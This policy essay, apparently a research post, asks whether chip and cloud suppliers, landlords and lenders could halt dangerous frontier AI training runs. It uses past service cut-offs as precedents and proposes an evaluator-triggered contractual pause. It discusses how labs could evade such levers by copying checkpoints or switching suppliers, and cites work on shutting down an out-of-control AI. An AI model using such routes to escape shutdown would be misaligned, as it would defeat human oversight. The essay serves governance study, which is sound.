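Colossus 1 may also be poorly suited to very large training runs. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. The site contains several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a training run the faster ones may have to wait for the slower ones. Mixing chips matters much less for inference.

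If SpaceX had taken back Colossus 1 last summer, the first effect would probably have been lower limits for Claude subscribers, while Anthropic continued training on chips from Amazon, Google and others. Anthropic might then have moved some of its training chips to serving customers, which would have slowed its next model. But Anthropic would have decided how to divide the lost capacity, and could have protected the training run.

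Losing the capacity would more directly limit a finished model that was causing harm. Anthropic could still run the model in other data centers, though for fewer users.

SpaceX may now have more leverage over Anthropic's training. The June and October agreements go beyond Colossus 1, and Anthropic also uses the newer Colossus II site. SpaceX said in May that it was training Grok 5 there (quoted in Willison, 2026). Neither company has said how much of the current capacity Anthropic uses for training.

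### A landlord with a rival model

Grok competes with Claude, so SpaceX might gain customers if Anthropic lost its chips. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years. His main doubt was about Musk, who "can change his mind", rather than the contract's wording.

If SpaceX ever accused Claude of harming humanity, Anthropic could also question whether SpaceX applies the same standard to itself. Euronews reported that in early 2026, Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, and that regulators on three continents opened investigations. Anthropic could similarly compare Google's demands with Google's treatment of Gemini.

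SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Between July and September 2026, SpaceX received $5.03 billion, or 34.5 percent of its revenue, from a customer its filing identifies only as "Customer B". Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting computers to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). At full delivery, 90 days of service to Anthropic will be worth about $9.3 billion.

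SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent the chips to someone else. That is probably true in the current shortage, though it would have to find customers able to take over a contract of that size. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports that Musk publicly mocked Anthropic's fears about AI in November while continuing to rent to it. There is no sign that SpaceX has tried to take back the chips.

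### Amazon and WikiLeaks

Cloud companies have gone further with customers outside AI. On November 28, 2010, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing secret cables from American diplomats. It moved its site to AWS after attackers flooded its servers in Sweden with traffic. On November 30, the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about hosting the site. Amazon removed it the next day.

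Amazon denied that the government's questions had caused its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken the AWS terms, which required customers to own the rights to their content and to make sure it did not injure anyone. In Amazon's view, WikiLeaks could not have edited 250,000 cables carefully enough to protect the people named in them.

Amazon dropped WikiLeaks over harm it expected, without proof that anyone had been hurt. A supplier worried about a dangerous model would also have to act on expected harm. But in Amazon's case, anyone could read the published cables, and officials had already condemned the release. WikiLeaks was back online through European hosts within hours.

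### Amazon and Parler

AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Over several weeks, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. After Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS decided that Parler could not control such posts. On January 9, AWS told Parler that it would suspend service just before midnight on January 10.

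Parler sued the next day, arguing that AWS should have given it 30 days to fix any breach and had conspired with Twitter, a rival network that was also an AWS customer. It asked for an injunction to restore service, which Judge Barbara Rothstein denied on January 21. She found little evidence of a conspiracy and noted that the contract let AWS immediately suspend a customer that breached it. She also held that the public interest did not favor making AWS host violent posts.

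The ruling would help a supplier whose contract had a similar suspension clause and who could point to a clear breach. It would help much less if the contract had no such clause, as with CoreWeave and OpenAI, or if the supplier's only complaint was that a model might become dangerous.

Parler needed about five weeks to return with a smaller hosting company. It lost most of its momentum in that time, though Apple and Google had also removed its app from their stores. Parler's AWS bill is not public, but even $1 million a month would have been less than 0.03 percent of AWS's 2020 revenue of $45.4 billion.

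### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Microsoft had published a review in May that found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people.

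Microsoft opened a second review with help from an outside law firm. On September 25, it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It left the ministry's other services running.

Microsoft said it had confirmed parts of the report without reading the customer's data. It looked at its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, which showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. These records helped because the allegation included how much data was stored and where, but similar records would not help a supplier check whether a model can design a virus.

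The cut-off came 50 days after the first article. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of publication. The unit's bill is not public, but the Israeli military had reportedly agreed to pay Microsoft at least $10 million for engineering support, about 0.004 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

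On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to email and other office software. Nayara said it had received no notice and had paid for its licenses in full. It asked the Delhi High Court to restore the service, pointing out that neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions. Microsoft restored access by July 30, before the court ruled.

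Microsoft was responding more to legal risk than to anything Nayara had done with the software. The case shows that a supplier may act quickly when a government publishes a name on a list, even if lawyers could argue about whether the list applies. The supplier may also reverse itself quickly when it faces a court and an unhappy government in a large market.

| | WikiLeaks | Parler | Israeli unit | Nayara |
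|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Leaked cables and a senator's questions | Violent posts and the attack on the Capitol | News reports of mass surveillance | EU sanctions |
| Source of the evidence | WikiLeaks' own website | Parler's own posts | Leaks to journalists, then Microsoft's records | The EU's published list |
| Notice | None publicly known | About a day, after weeks of complaints | No full notice period disclosed, but the reports gave it seven weeks' warning | None, according to Nayara |
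| Share of supplier's revenue | Not published, but tiny | Not published, but almost certainly under 0.1% | Not published, but tiny | Not published, but tiny |
| Outcome | Back online within hours | Offline for about five weeks | Lost some services, after moving its data | Service restored after about eight days |

### Dangerous software

The case of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, is closer to the problem of a dangerous model. In July 2021, Amnesty International published technical evidence that NSO had used Amazon's services to help deliver its Pegasus spyware to people's phones. AWS then shut down the accounts involved. It had not visibly responded when the news site Motherboard reported on NSO's use of Amazon's servers more than a year earlier.

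AWS acted against NSO because NSO's spyware was attacking people through AWS's network. There is no sign that AWS ever objected to NSO writing the spyware, which is the stage comparable to a lab training a hacking model.

### Refusals and delays involving AI labs

Labs sometimes wait for compute. In 2024, the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft was not giving them enough. The reported causes were cost and limited capacity, and OpenAI responded by finding other suppliers. Nvidia reportedly wanted to approve some cloud companies' customers, but its reasons were also commercial.

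The most serious threat to a lab's supply came from the US government. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They kept supplying Anthropic, and several signed larger deals with it later that year. This suggests that a supplier will tolerate considerable political pressure to keep a customer of this size, although here the government was punishing Anthropic for being too cautious.

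A supplier could have turned a lab away privately. Companies rarely publicize the business they decline, and confidentiality clauses would discourage both sides from discussing a dispute. Suspending a large training run would be harder to hide, because hundreds of employees at the lab would know and a listed company might have to tell its investors.

### Would the same thing happen to a training run?

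The past cut-offs had three things in common that a secret, lawful training run by a major customer would lack.

In three of these cases, outsiders could see the problem. Anyone could read the cables WikiLeaks published, Parler users could take screenshots of violent posts, and the EU named Nayara in its published sanctions. In the Israeli case, the public learned about the recordings only because insiders leaked the details. Microsoft acted after the story was published, even though its own earlier review had found nothing wrong. A training run has no readers or users, so the supplier will face no pressure unless someone at the lab talks.

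The supplier could also name a rule or law that the customer had arguably broken, but a lab can train a dangerous model without breaking the supplier's acceptable use policy or any law. Large labs may also have negotiated contracts that forbid the supplier from cutting a lab off even if it does break the rules.

Finally, losing the customer cost the supplier almost nothing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all cloud customers are small, so four cases chosen at random would probably involve small ones. But suppliers do seem to be more patient with large customers. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores over the sexualized images. Both companies kept the apps, although the harm was public and arguably illegal. No chip or cloud supplier is known to have cut off xAI over the images.

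A leak could make a training run more like the Israeli case. Suppose that with 100 days of training left, a whistleblower gives a newspaper test results showing that a lab's model can help make a biological weapon. If the supplier took as long to act as Microsoft did, it would act 50 days later, halfway through the remaining training.

The lab would also have plenty of time to save its work, even with only the day's notice that Parler received. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights might take up about 16 terabytes, a five-hundredth of the data that Unit 8200 reportedly moved. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the lab could copy it elsewhere in a little over 20 minutes. But the lab would still need to find thousands of free chips, which is much harder than finding a host for a website.

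A startup on standard cloud terms is the lab most likely to lose access to computing in this way. If a newspaper reported that it was training a model to attack hospitals, AWS could cut it off under a security clause to escape the bad publicity, and would lose very little revenue.

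## How much leverage is left when labs own data centers?

No cloud company could cut off a lab that owns its chips, buildings and power supply. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI comes closest to this. The data centers that most other labs call their own belong to landlords, and outside companies often run the machines inside. But the largest labs now divide their work among several suppliers, which reduces each supplier's leverage. If one supplier withdrew a quarter of such a lab's computers on 90 days' notice, the loss would probably delay a training run by a month at most. A startup with a single supplier could lose several months.

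### Who can switch off the machines?

A lab can arrange its computing in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Renting cloud capacity | The cloud company | The cloud company, by closing the account or cutting the network or power |
| Leasing a whole building | The lab, a cloud company or a finance company | Whoever runs the machines, and the landlord if it runs the power and cooling |
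| Owning chips in someone else's building | The lab | The lab, and the landlord by cutting power or cooling |
| Owning everything | The lab | The lab, and the power company if the site depends on the grid |

A landlord may be able to cut a tenant's power but have no right to do it. If the tenant pays its rent and does not damage the building, the landlord would usually break the lease by turning off the tenant's machines. A cloud company can at least cite its acceptable-use policy, but a landlord rents out space and electricity and has little reason to write rules about what the tenant's computers calculate.

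A finance company that leases chips to a lab can repossess them if the lab stops paying. Repossession would probably take weeks because the finance company normally has no staff in the building, whereas a cloud company can disable an account in minutes.

### Where the labs stand

SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, puts Colossus 2's capacity at 1,246 megawatts. SpaceXAI installed its own gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so it also depends less on the local power company. Data republished by Globaia show that SpaceXAI has about 12,000 older Nvidia chips in an Atlanta building owned by QTS. QTS could cut power to those chips, but their computing power is less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's.

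Meta owns the chips at Prometheus, a 676-megawatt site in Ohio, so no cloud company could interrupt a run there. CoreWeave's rights against Meta cover only the servers Meta rents from it. Meta does have a landlord at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the project and Meta leases the buildings.

OpenAI does not own the main data center in its Stargate building program, at Abilene, Texas. According to a report quoted by Siegler, a technology writer, the developer Crusoe is building the site, Blue Owl and another fund own part of it, and Oracle leases it for 15 years and rents the chips to OpenAI. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the chips' owner and expects the site to host OpenAI's largest cluster (*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*). OpenAI is therefore an ordinary cloud customer there, and Oracle can switch off the machines. Oracle will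 also own the chips at a larger site that another developer, Vantage, is building 20 kilometers away (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*).

OpenAI will be more independent of cloud companies at its Ohio campus. But SB Energy will own and operate the campus and build a $33 billion power plant for it, and the first 800 megawatts will not open until 2028, Deutscher reported. OpenAI may eventually own campuses itself. In November 2026 it made promises about electricity costs at future campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*.

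Anthropic is moving from cloud rental to leasing. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and puts them in buildings that other companies run for it. The first of these buildings opened this year. Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack, a neocloud, as a provider of data center development and operations, so at Fluidstack's sites an operator other than Amazon or Google can shut off the chips.

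In June, Anthropic was also planning to lease and manage its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements, according to a Reuters summary carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Its largest known site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, is still a cloud rental, and Amazon owns the chips there. Epoch AI ranks the site second in the world at 1,037 megawatts.

Smaller labs mostly rent their computing power. Ineffable Intelligence uses Google Cloud and appears to have no large data center of its own. Cursor, which makes coding software, trains on SpaceXAI's chips at Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SpaceX has since signed an agreement to merge with Cursor. As Cursor's owner, SpaceX could stop its training runs without relying on a contract.

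### Several suppliers

If a lab can combine all its computers on one run, losing a supplier that provides a share s of its capacity means that a run that would have taken T days takes T ÷ (1 − s) days.

| Equal suppliers | Share lost if one leaves | Length of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | It stops |
| 2 | 50% | 180 days |
| 4 | 25% | 120 days |
| 10 | 10% | 100 days |

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's capacity is probably no more than about 30 percent. Parekh put Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. SpaceX's two Colossus sites total about 1.5 gigawatts, and SpaceX also uses them for Grok and Cursor. Unless SpaceX builds as fast as Anthropic's other suppliers, its share will shrink.

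Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, said Anthropic's varied suppliers gave it more room for error than a smaller lab has, but "not unlimited cushion". He also distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that is powered and running, which matters because a lab that loses a supplier in 2027 can't replace it with one whose data center opens in 2028.

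A lab with many suppliers can still depend heavily on one company. OpenAI can move a run from Oracle to Microsoft or CoreWeave fairly easily because all three rent out Nvidia chips, but this also means Nvidia could affect all three. Anthropic uses four families of chips, so it depends less on any one designer. However, Google rents it cloud capacity, designs the TPUs Anthropic uses, and guarantees some of the rent on Fluidstack's buildings. In a dispute with Google, Anthropic might therefore lose much more than its Google Cloud account.

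### Losing a quarter of the computers

Suppose a lab uses 400,000 identical chips, 100,000 from each of four suppliers, for a training run that should take 90 days. If one supplier gives 90 days' notice that it will withdraw its chips, the delay depends on when the run begins.

| Run begins | Days at full speed | Days at three-quarters speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the notice arrives | 90 | 0 | None |
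| 30 days later | 60 | 40 | 10 days |
| 60 days later | 30 | 80 | 20 days |
| When the notice ends | 0 | 120 | 30 days |

This assumes that the remaining 300,000 chips work together perfectly. If slow links between sites wasted a tenth of their time, the run in the last row would take 133 days.

Now suppose the whole run is on the departing supplier's 100,000 chips. If the run began 60 days into the notice period, it would stop with 60 days of work left. The lab could restart from its latest checkpoint at another site, after clearing other work off 100,000 chips there and adapting its software. If these preparations took four weeks, the run would finish four weeks late.

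A run is much more likely to stop completely if the supplier suspends service without warning, because a lab that received notice could start the run somewhere else.

The lab can also choose which work to sacrifice. Suppose it uses 30 percent of its chips for customers, 30 percent for its main training run and 40 percent for experiments. If it loses a quarter of its chips, it can cut experiments to 15 percent of the original total and finish the run on time. Its later models would suffer, but a supplier that withheld chips because it was worried about the current run would not have delayed it.

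### What slows a move

Differences between chip types are probably the biggest obstacle to moving a training run. Software that runs well on Amazon's Trainium must be changed to run well on Google's TPUs or Nvidia's chips, and the lab has to check that the model still learns properly after the switch. Anthropic's software for placing work on different chips took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reported. A younger lab probably has nothing like it. Even Anthropic might need weeks to move a half-finished run to another chip family.

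The lab can't simply combine whatever chips it has left, either, because a mixture slows training. xAI's Colossus 1, for example, has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. xAI reportedly got only 11 percent of its chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. At 11 percent, 220,000 chips do about as much work as 60,000 similar chips at 40 percent. The mixture may not explain the whole gap.

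Networks limit which sites a lab can combine for a training run. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* noted that Google has long been ahead in training across several data centers, and Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* describes the technique as a growing focus for the industry. As more labs learn to do this, each supplier's leverage will fall, because a lab that loses one site can more easily continue training at the others.

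Copying data is rarely a serious obstacle if the lab prepares. A checkpoint can move in minutes, but a training dataset with a lot of video might fill 10 petabytes and take about nine days to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. A lab that already keeps copies at several sites would avoid the wait.

Spare capacity is much harder to find. Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. A lab that loses a large site would therefore have to take chips from its own experiments and products, or outbid other customers for short-term capacity.

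### Do custom chips make a lab independent?

A lab that designs its own chip no longer has to wait for Nvidia's allocation. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. But OpenAI still needs Broadcom to help develop the chips and a manufacturer to produce them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them.

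Custom chips can also make a lab more vulnerable at a particular site. If Oracle cut off a run on Nvidia chips, OpenAI could look for the same chips at a dozen other companies, but it would have nowhere to rent replacements if a landlord shut down a building full of OpenAI's custom chips. Custom chips help a lab most if it spreads them over several buildings and can still train on Nvidia's.

### Who gains leverage when the cloud company drops out?

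A single cloud contract can turn into half a dozen agreements when a lab leases its own site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the companies behind more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's TPUs:

- A special finance company, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
- Developers such as TeraWulf build the data centers, and separate project companies own them.
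- Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic.
- Broadcom protects most of the chip lenders if Anthropic stops paying, and Google protects the building lenders if Fluidstack stops paying.

Chip suppliers such as Nvidia keep their leverage over deliveries but can do little about chips already in use. After a default, Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google can pay Fluidstack's missed rent and take over the lease, but neither Google nor Broadcom can use these rights just because a model is dangerous.

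Lenders have the most influence before they sign. They expect to release the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, and could have asked for a safety audit before each one. Such audits would have delayed new chips without affecting those already running. But Broadcom protects $30 billion of the debt, so those lenders have less reason to worry about how Anthropic behaves. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who charge 8.5 percent interest, would lose more if a disaster ruined the company.

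Broadcom and its financial partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. If they succeed, these two rivals could depend on the same chip supplier and many of the same lenders, and a safety condition in those loans could affect both labs. Amazon and Microsoft each supply both labs, so a safety condition in their cloud contracts could also affect both.

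Landlords and power companies control whole sites, so they can't easily stop one training run without stopping everything else there. They also need steady payments for much longer than a run lasts. Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements have initial terms of 20 years, and SB Energy will need OpenAI's money to pay for its new power plant. A regulated utility usually has to serve any customer that follows its rules and pays its bills.

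None of these companies is clearly better placed than a cloud company to judge whether a model is dangerous. Landlords and power companies can see how much electricity a site uses, and lenders can ask for financial reports, but none of them can learn from this what a model can do. Fluidstack works more closely with the machines but has little reason to employ biologists. Google has the expertise, but it has a competing model. A lender would probably do best to require a report from an independent auditor, since it already relies on outside experts to inspect buildings and equipment.

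### Which labs could a supplier still delay?

These rough estimates assume that the supplier may legally withdraw and that the lab tries hard to continue.

| Lab | Supplier | Likely delay to a current run |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with one cloud company | That company | One to several months, or longer if other suppliers refuse it |
| OpenAI | Oracle, without notice | One to two months if the run is at Abilene |
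| Anthropic | Amazon, without notice | One to three months if the run is on Trainium |
| Anthropic | SpaceX, with 90 days' notice | No more than about a month |
| Meta | CoreWeave | None on Meta's own chips, and perhaps several weeks on rented ones |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Almost none, though the next run could start months late |

OpenAI's delay would depend largely on whether another supplier could free up a large enough cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has the computing power of about 1,019,000 H100s and Microsoft's Atlanta site 769,000. If Microsoft lent OpenAI the whole site, 60 days of remaining work would take about 80 days, plus the time needed to move. Microsoft would have to displace its own work or other customers to do this.

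The startup faces the longest delay because it has no chips to take from other projects and may lack the money to outbid a large lab. It is also less likely to be training one of the most capable models, although a small model trained on biology data could still be dangerous.

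## Should suppliers have a safety veto, and how could one work?

A supplier is well placed to stop a training run but not to judge whether the model is dangerous, and it may be building a competing model. The best compromise is probably to let the supplier pause a run, for a few weeks at most, once an independent evaluator confirms that the lab missed or failed a safety test it had agreed to in advance. No published compute contract is known to contain such a clause, but loans, ship insurance and export contracts use similar ones.

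### Why involve suppliers?

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case. Only a few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier training run, and each typically serves several labs, so a regulator could reach most of the industry through them. They already keep useful billing records and can cut off a customer directly.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Later proposals would give suppliers a bigger role. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), only verified and approved customers could rent enough compute to train a frontier model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that suppliers could refuse to serve unlicensed firms.

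In these proposals, suppliers mostly enforce government rules. But in one paragraph, Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers could also add safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. Heim and colleagues also want governments to oversee the suppliers, and perhaps license them.

Speed is the best argument for letting a supplier act first. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not lawfully cut power to an out-of-control AI system quickly. A cloud company or data center operator could disconnect the system voluntarily, but if the company refused, officials would probably need a court order. The paper is about finished models, but officials would also need time to get an order against a training run.

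### Should infrastructure be neutral?

Cloudflare, which protects websites from cyberattacks, cut off the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the conspiracy forum 8chan in 2019. After each decision, authoritarian governments sent it many more requests to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's own justification. Cloudflare executives Prince and Starzak concluded in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that the company lacked the "political legitimacy" to decide what should be online. They wanted legislatures and courts to decide instead.

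More than 50 civil-society groups argue more broadly in a joint statement, Protect the Stack, that infrastructure companies can often remove only a whole site or account, rarely offer a meaningful appeal, and create tools that governments will try to take over. Customers may also find it expensive or impossible to switch to another company.

Supporters of a safety veto can reply that these arguments concern online speech, whereas a training run has no audience. A lab is also a known customer with lawyers, so a supplier can easily give it notice and a chance to appeal. Cloudflare itself accepts more responsibility for material it hosts, including malware, than for sites it only protects, and renting out chips is closer to hosting. Cloudflare also struggled to stay neutral. In September 2022, three days after the executives' post, it blocked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate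 threat to human life.

The digital-rights group EFF, which launched Protect the Stack, accepts that not every internet company is infrastructure. It worries mainly about cut-offs that leave someone "with little or no recourse". This concern applies strongly to AI labs because replacement chips are hard to find.

Governments may also pressure suppliers, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attempt to isolate Anthropic showed. Anthropic's suppliers might have found it harder to refuse him if they had been able to suspend any customer they considered dangerous. A clause that applies only after a specific test result would be much harder for officials to exploit.

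### Rivals and less careful suppliers

Labs have good reason to distrust a supplier's judgment. Google competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it, so it might be too strict in order to hold back a rival, or too lenient in order to protect its investment. Musk's claim that SpaceX could take back Anthropic's chips raises the same problem, because SpaceX has its own model. Heim and colleagues want rules that keep suppliers sufficiently independent of their customers, and point out that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may compete on it. A contract can partly solve the problem by giving the safety decision to someone else.

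A lab could also move to a less strict supplier. Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to hide a frontier run by splitting it among suppliers, because a lab could need more than ten of them to stay below a well-chosen compute threshold at each. But a lab that left openly would need only one willing supplier with enough spare chips. The chip shortage makes this harder today, though it may not last.

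*Beyond Training* also cites the objection that efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through large cloud companies partly obsolete. The objection applies more to control over how people use existing models than to control over the largest new training runs.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, concede that contractual oversight "will hold the willing" but not the unwilling. They suggest that binding limits should take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as some treaties do, so that the first lab to agree is not at a disadvantage. Suppliers could not safely copy this by agreeing together to refuse a lab, because that could be an illegal group boycott. A law requiring the same clause in every very large compute contract would avoid that risk and leave labs fewer places to get compute without the clause.

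### A trigger that someone else can check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also make the most direct recent proposal for compute contracts. They want cloud companies, insurers and investment funds to make independent supervision a condition of "money, cover, and compute", but they do not draft a contract clause. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

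Ship insurance shows how such a condition can work. An insurer can't watch every ship, so it relies on a classification society, an independent body that inspects ships. Under the London market's standard 1983 hull clauses, a policy ends automatically if the society withdraws its approval. If the ship is at sea, the policy continues until the ship reaches its next port.

A compute contract could rely on an evaluator inside the lab. The evaluator would tell the supplier only whether the lab had passed, failed or missed an agreed test, so the supplier would not have to judge the model or see the lab's secrets.

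A missed test is the easiest trigger to confirm, much as a lender can tell when a borrower's accounts are late. The contract could define a failed test by the danger thresholds in the lab's own safety framework. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Suppose a lab claims that its model can't substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. If the evaluator disproved that claim during training, the supplier could act without interpreting a vague word such as "harm".

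The evaluator would need to be independent of both companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes using evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. By that standard, Google could not send its own staff to test Anthropic's models. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings.

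Some of the necessary arrangements are beginning to appear. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

Another kind of trigger could depend on how a lab uses its chips, which auditors could check. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. A contract could require a new safety test if the audit showed that a run had exceeded its declared size.

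### From questions to a pause

A supplier that can only do nothing or close the whole account will probably do nothing. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access, reducing its compute or stopping one job. Lenders also escalate gradually. CoreWeave's lenders, for example, can act on a billing shortfall only after giving the company a chance to make it up.

A safety clause might work like this, with time limits that the companies could adjust:

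| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator reports a missed or failed test, and the supplier asks the lab for an explanation |
| 3 | If the lab has not resolved the problem, the supplier holds back new capacity |
| 7 | The lab saves a checkpoint and pauses the run |
| 14 | An independent panel rules on any appeal |
| 28 | The pause ends unless a public authority extends it |

The lab could end the pause at any time by passing the test. If a model were already attacking outside systems, the supplier could go straight to the pause, and the appeal would start immediately. The longest ordinary pause would be 21 days, which would add 18 percent to a 116-day run.

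Pausing one run instead of the whole account also addresses part of the civil-society groups' objection about blunt tools, because the lab could still use the same chips to serve customers or work on safeguards. On bare-metal servers, the supplier would need the evaluator to confirm that the lab hadn't restarted the run.

### Keeping the model and paying the bills

The clause should guarantee that the lab keeps its checkpoints. Otherwise, a lab might resist even a short pause for fear of losing months of work. The supplier could store an encrypted copy without having the key, and the lab could keep another copy elsewhere. But the lab could use that copy to continue training with another supplier, so it would have to promise not to during the pause, and the evaluator would have to check that it complied.

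The contract should require the lab to keep paying during a safety pause, so that the supplier has no financial reason to ignore a risk. If CoreWeave paused its first OpenAI contract for 21 days without charging, it would lose about $137 million. Its billing over three months would fall to about 77 percent of plan, below the 85 percent that its lenders require. The contract should also state that a safety pause does not suspend the whole agreement, since some loans treat such a suspension as a default.

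If the lab paid the full fee during a pause, the supplier could be tempted to prolong the pause, because idle chips use less electricity. The lab could therefore pay the normal fee minus whatever the supplier saves on power. If the supplier had paused the run without a valid report from the evaluator, it would have to refund the fees.

### Protection from lawsuits and a fast appeal

The clause could protect a supplier from breach-of-contract claims if it followed the agreed steps in good faith, but leave it liable if it invented a safety concern to help its own model.

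Victims of a later disaster would not have signed the contract, so only lawmakers could protect the supplier from their lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes similar protection for developers, under which those that chose certification by government-authorized private bodies would be shielded from liability when customers misused their models. US law already protects banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious-activity reports. A similar rule for cloud companies would also make it easier for CoreWeave to contact a regulator despite its confidentiality clauses.

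A fast appeal, modelled on British construction law, would answer much of the complaint about due process. Under that law, either side of a building contract can ask an independent adjudicator for a decision, normally within 28 days, and both must follow it until a court or arbitrator settles the dispute. Four weeks is a long time to leave a training run idle, so a compute contract could set a limit of seven days. The appeal panel would decide whether the evaluator had applied the agreed test properly and whether the pause was proportionate, without having to decide how much risk society should accept from AI.

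### The supplier's judgment or a public order?

The evaluator-based clause is a compromise between a supplier that decides alone and one that only obeys a public authority.

| | Supplier decides alone | Evaluator confirms a trigger | Public authority orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely speed | Minutes to days | About a week, or immediately in an emergency | Days to months, depending on the law |
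| Evidence | Mostly usage records and tips | Agreed tests inside the lab | Whatever the authority can demand |
| Main danger | Bias toward or against the lab | Weak tests or a captured evaluator | Delay or political misuse |
| OpenAI's May 2025 CoreWeave contract | Not allowed | Would need an amendment | Allowed if the order is binding and requires suspension |

A public authority has a better claim than a supplier does to decide what risks the public should bear, and its order would protect the supplier from most contract claims. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block dangerous AI. But Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the US government would need new legal powers before it could rely on suppliers to halt training runs.

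Even an authority with strong powers might not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 although the Swiss regulator had worried about it for years. The regulator had used many of its powers but never the most drastic one.

Legislators could require a safety-pause clause in supply contracts, so that the public would set the rule and suppliers could enforce it quickly. EU law already takes this approach to exports. Exporters of certain sensitive goods must ban re-export to Russia in their contracts, with adequate remedies if the buyer breaks the ban, and must tell the authorities about any breach.

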